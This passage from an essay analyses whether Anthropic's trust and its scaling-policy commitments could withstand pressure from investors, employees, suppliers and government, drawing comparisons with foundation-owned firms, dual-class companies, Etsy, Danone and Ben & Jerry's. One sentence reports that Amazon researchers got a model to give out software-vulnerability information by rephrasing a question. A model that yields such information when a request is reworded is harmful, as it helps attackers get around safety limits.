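Karnofsky defended the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, and many readers objected. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy was a binding commitment. Another argued that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because they could rewrite the policy if they didn't. A third complained that few people had mentioned the fortunes that Amodei and, through his marriage, Karnofsky stood to gain from the share sale.

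Karnofsky answered that anyone should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically. He had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, and he thought the political will to slow AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped. This is a reasonable defence of changing the policy, but it doesn't address the complaint about who can change it. A promise that leaders can revise whenever they change their minds binds them only if someone else can object, and at Anthropic that would have to be the trust.

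The trust has been slow to take up its role. Time reported in 2024 that it would choose three of five directors by that November, but the directors it chose did not form a majority until the spring of 2026. Its membership also changes quickly. *The Trust* lists Neil "Buddy" Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as the three trustees that spring. By October Cuéllar had left and two others had joined, and only Shah had served since the trust began in 2023. The current members do not fit well with the description given in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the outside lawyers who worked on the trust, who called it a group of experts in AI and ethics.

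Employees can also check the trust's control over one of its four board seats. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. In a serious dispute, employees may therefore decide whether the trust has a majority on the board.

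Anthropic replies that trustees without a financial stake are independent enough to weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders. When it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment as a trustee, Anthropic said the trust "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". Shah, the trust's chair, told Anthropic that two of the trust's appointments, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent and Reed Hastings of Netflix, had strengthened the company's governance. The trustees also advise the board and management on the risks of AI, as Anthropic explained when Fontaine joined.

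This reply shows that the trustees are independent of investors and have done some work. Critics mainly doubt that the trustees would oppose the founders, and nobody can point to a public case in which they did. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed with every important decision or changed some of them in private. Anthropic could partly settle this by publishing the trust's advice whenever the company changes its safety policy.

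Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This would be a good test because a pause would then cost the company money it had led investors to expect. Anthropic's six-week training delay was easier to accept because the company had raised more than $100 billion a few days earlier.

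### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations own many large companies in northern Europe, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk in Denmark and Bosch in Germany. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012.

| Average | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
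| Companies that closed or disappeared in a merger | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 52% | 42% |
| Long-termism index (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Employees | 817 | 38 |

The last row shows why the raw figures can be misleading, because large companies are less likely to fail whoever owns them. Thomsen and colleagues therefore adjusted for size, industry and profits, and repeated the comparison among large companies only. Foundation-owned companies still closed less often, but the difference from family-owned companies was no longer clear, which suggests that any committed long-term owner may provide much of the benefit.

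These results support the idea that a foundation can resist pressure for quick profits, but they apply poorly to a pause commitment. A Danish industrial foundation's main purpose is to preserve its company, and Thomsen and colleagues excluded charitable foundations for which the business was secondary. A foundation of the kind they studied would have good reason to oppose a pause that endangered the company. Foundation-owned companies also borrow less and rely heavily on their own earnings. An AI laboratory that needs tens of billions of dollars of outside money can't finance itself that way.

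Research on environmental and social commitments is closer to the question. Schröder and Thomsen's working paper, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability International Evidence*, covers listed companies in 28 countries from 2003 to 2020. Foundation-owned companies had higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings than similar family firms, and ratings no lower than those of similar investor-owned companies. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, an article for general readers, puts the advantage at 7.7 to 8.3 points over "conventional counterparts", which makes the result sound stronger than the working paper's cautious comparison with investor-owned companies.

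Schröder and Thomsen used difference-in-differences to compare how the ESG ratings of foundation-owned and other companies changed after the 2008 financial crisis began. According to Copenhagen Business School, foundation-owned companies kept up their environmental and social work while others cut back, and those with charitable foundations did better than those with family foundations. This is the best evidence from other industries that protective ownership can preserve a commitment when money is short. However, ESG ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose, and keeping up a recycling programme costs far less than stopping the main product.

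Companies with such owners may also have been different from the start. A founder who permanently gives a company to a foundation probably cares more than most about its future, and may have hired managers who feel the same way. The later version of the study, *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, matches companies by size and industry, but nobody can match them by their founders' characters. The crisis comparison reduces this problem by measuring changes within companies, but can't remove it if those managers react differently to a recession.

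Foundation-owned companies seem to perform better economically when the foundation is more separate from the company's managers. Hansmann and Thomsen found this pattern in a study of 113 such companies, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*. They thought directors at a distance behave more like profit-seeking outside owners. OpenAI's foundation shares many directors with the business. More separation might help the foundation judge the managers, but the study gives no reason to think it would make the foundation more willing to give up profits.

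### Unequal votes and benefit companies

Founders and families can also keep control through shares with extra votes. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, examined US companies with two classes of shares and found that a company's value rose with the insiders' share of its profits and fell with their share of its votes. The estimates were similar but less certain when they tried to allow for differences between companies by using features that make unequal votes more likely, such as a company being named after a person. Anthropic's founders, who hold a much larger share of the votes than of the profits, have the combination that investors in the study valued least. Such low valuations are compatible with the good returns that Jay Ritter found at newly listed technology companies with several share classes, because investors who pay a low price at the start can earn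 more later.

Two families that controlled newspaper companies responded differently to pressure in 2007. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered $60 a share for Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, whose shares had been trading at about $36. The Bancroft family, which held 64% of the votes, at first turned the offer down, but within three months enough of its members had agreed to sell. In the New York Times Company's board election that year, investors holding 42% of the ordinary shares that were voted withheld their support, partly to protest the Ochs-Sulzberger family's control. The family kept control, even after the company stopped paying dividends in 2009. Unequal voting rights gave both families a choice, but the Bancrofts had to turn down a much larger immediate gain if they wanted to keep their company.

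A public commitment is weaker when the people who made it don't control the company. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was privately certified as a socially responsible "B Corp" when it went public in 2015, but it was legally an ordinary company and its founders had no special votes. In 2017, after its shares did badly and an investor with about 2% of them demanded changes, the board replaced the chief executive and the company cut more than a fifth of its staff. Etsy would have had to become a legal public benefit corporation to stay certified, but it let the certification lapse instead. Its share price nearly doubled between the start of May and the end of the year. Other improvements to the business probably caused most of that rise, but investors had little reason to regret the change.

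Legal status did not protect the chief executive of Danone, the French food company, either. In June 2020, more than 99% of the votes cast by shareholders supported giving the company a legally stated mission. Less than a year later, after activist investors complained about Danone's performance, the board removed Emmanuel Faber, who had championed the change. Danone kept the mission status. This suggests that investors may readily accept a mission in a company's charter and still dismiss the person most likely to make sacrifices for it.

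Ben & Jerry's had an arrangement closer to Anthropic's trust. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with responsibility for the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states sold or restricted their investments in Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. The independent board sued but failed to get a court order blocking the deal, and later settled. The board could speak for the mission but did not control the assets, which belonged to Unilever. Anthropic's trust is better placed because it elects directors who have authority over the company itself, as long as it can keep its seats filled.

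### Pressure that does not need a vote

Suppliers can hurt an AI company without holding any votes in it. Microsoft could threaten OpenAI's board in 2023 because it supplied OpenAI's computers and could hire its staff. Anthropic spreads its purchases over more suppliers, but some of them have several kinds of leverage over it. Zinner reports that Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November.

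Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $25 billion more, but it also sells competing models. In June 2026 its researchers found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities from the Fable 5 model by rephrasing a question. They took this finding to the White House, and the export controls that shut down two models followed, according to press reports cited in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026).

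The reports don't show that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic. Some say Amazon told Anthropic first, and Amazon had a lot to lose, since Anthropic accounted for more than half of its record profits in the previous quarter. Reporting a real danger would also have been responsible. But Amazon's information may have cost Anthropic 18 days of sales of its best models, and no voting rule would have prevented that.

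Employees paid in shares can push a company towards safety or away from it. Google's staff helped create its weapons pledge when the contracts at stake were tiny compared with the company's revenue. OpenAI's staff brought back the chief executive when their own share sale was at risk. Suppose Anthropic's trust nominated a director who favoured a year-long pause, and the nominating committee sent the choice to the employees. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose $1 million on paper if the pause lowered the price by 20%. Many might still vote for the director, but the trust couldn't stop those who disagreed from leaving for a rival.

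Government pressure comes from outside the company. Roytburg reports that by mid-June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Anthropic's founders and trustees could decide whether to accept that loss, but the company had to obey the export controls. They would have faced an even more severe test if Hegseth had carried out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. Wilfully disobeying an order under the act can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. It is unclear whether the act allows the government to make a company remove limits from a product. If a court decided that it does, Anthropic's directors, whoever had elected them, would have to give up the use restrictions or break the law.
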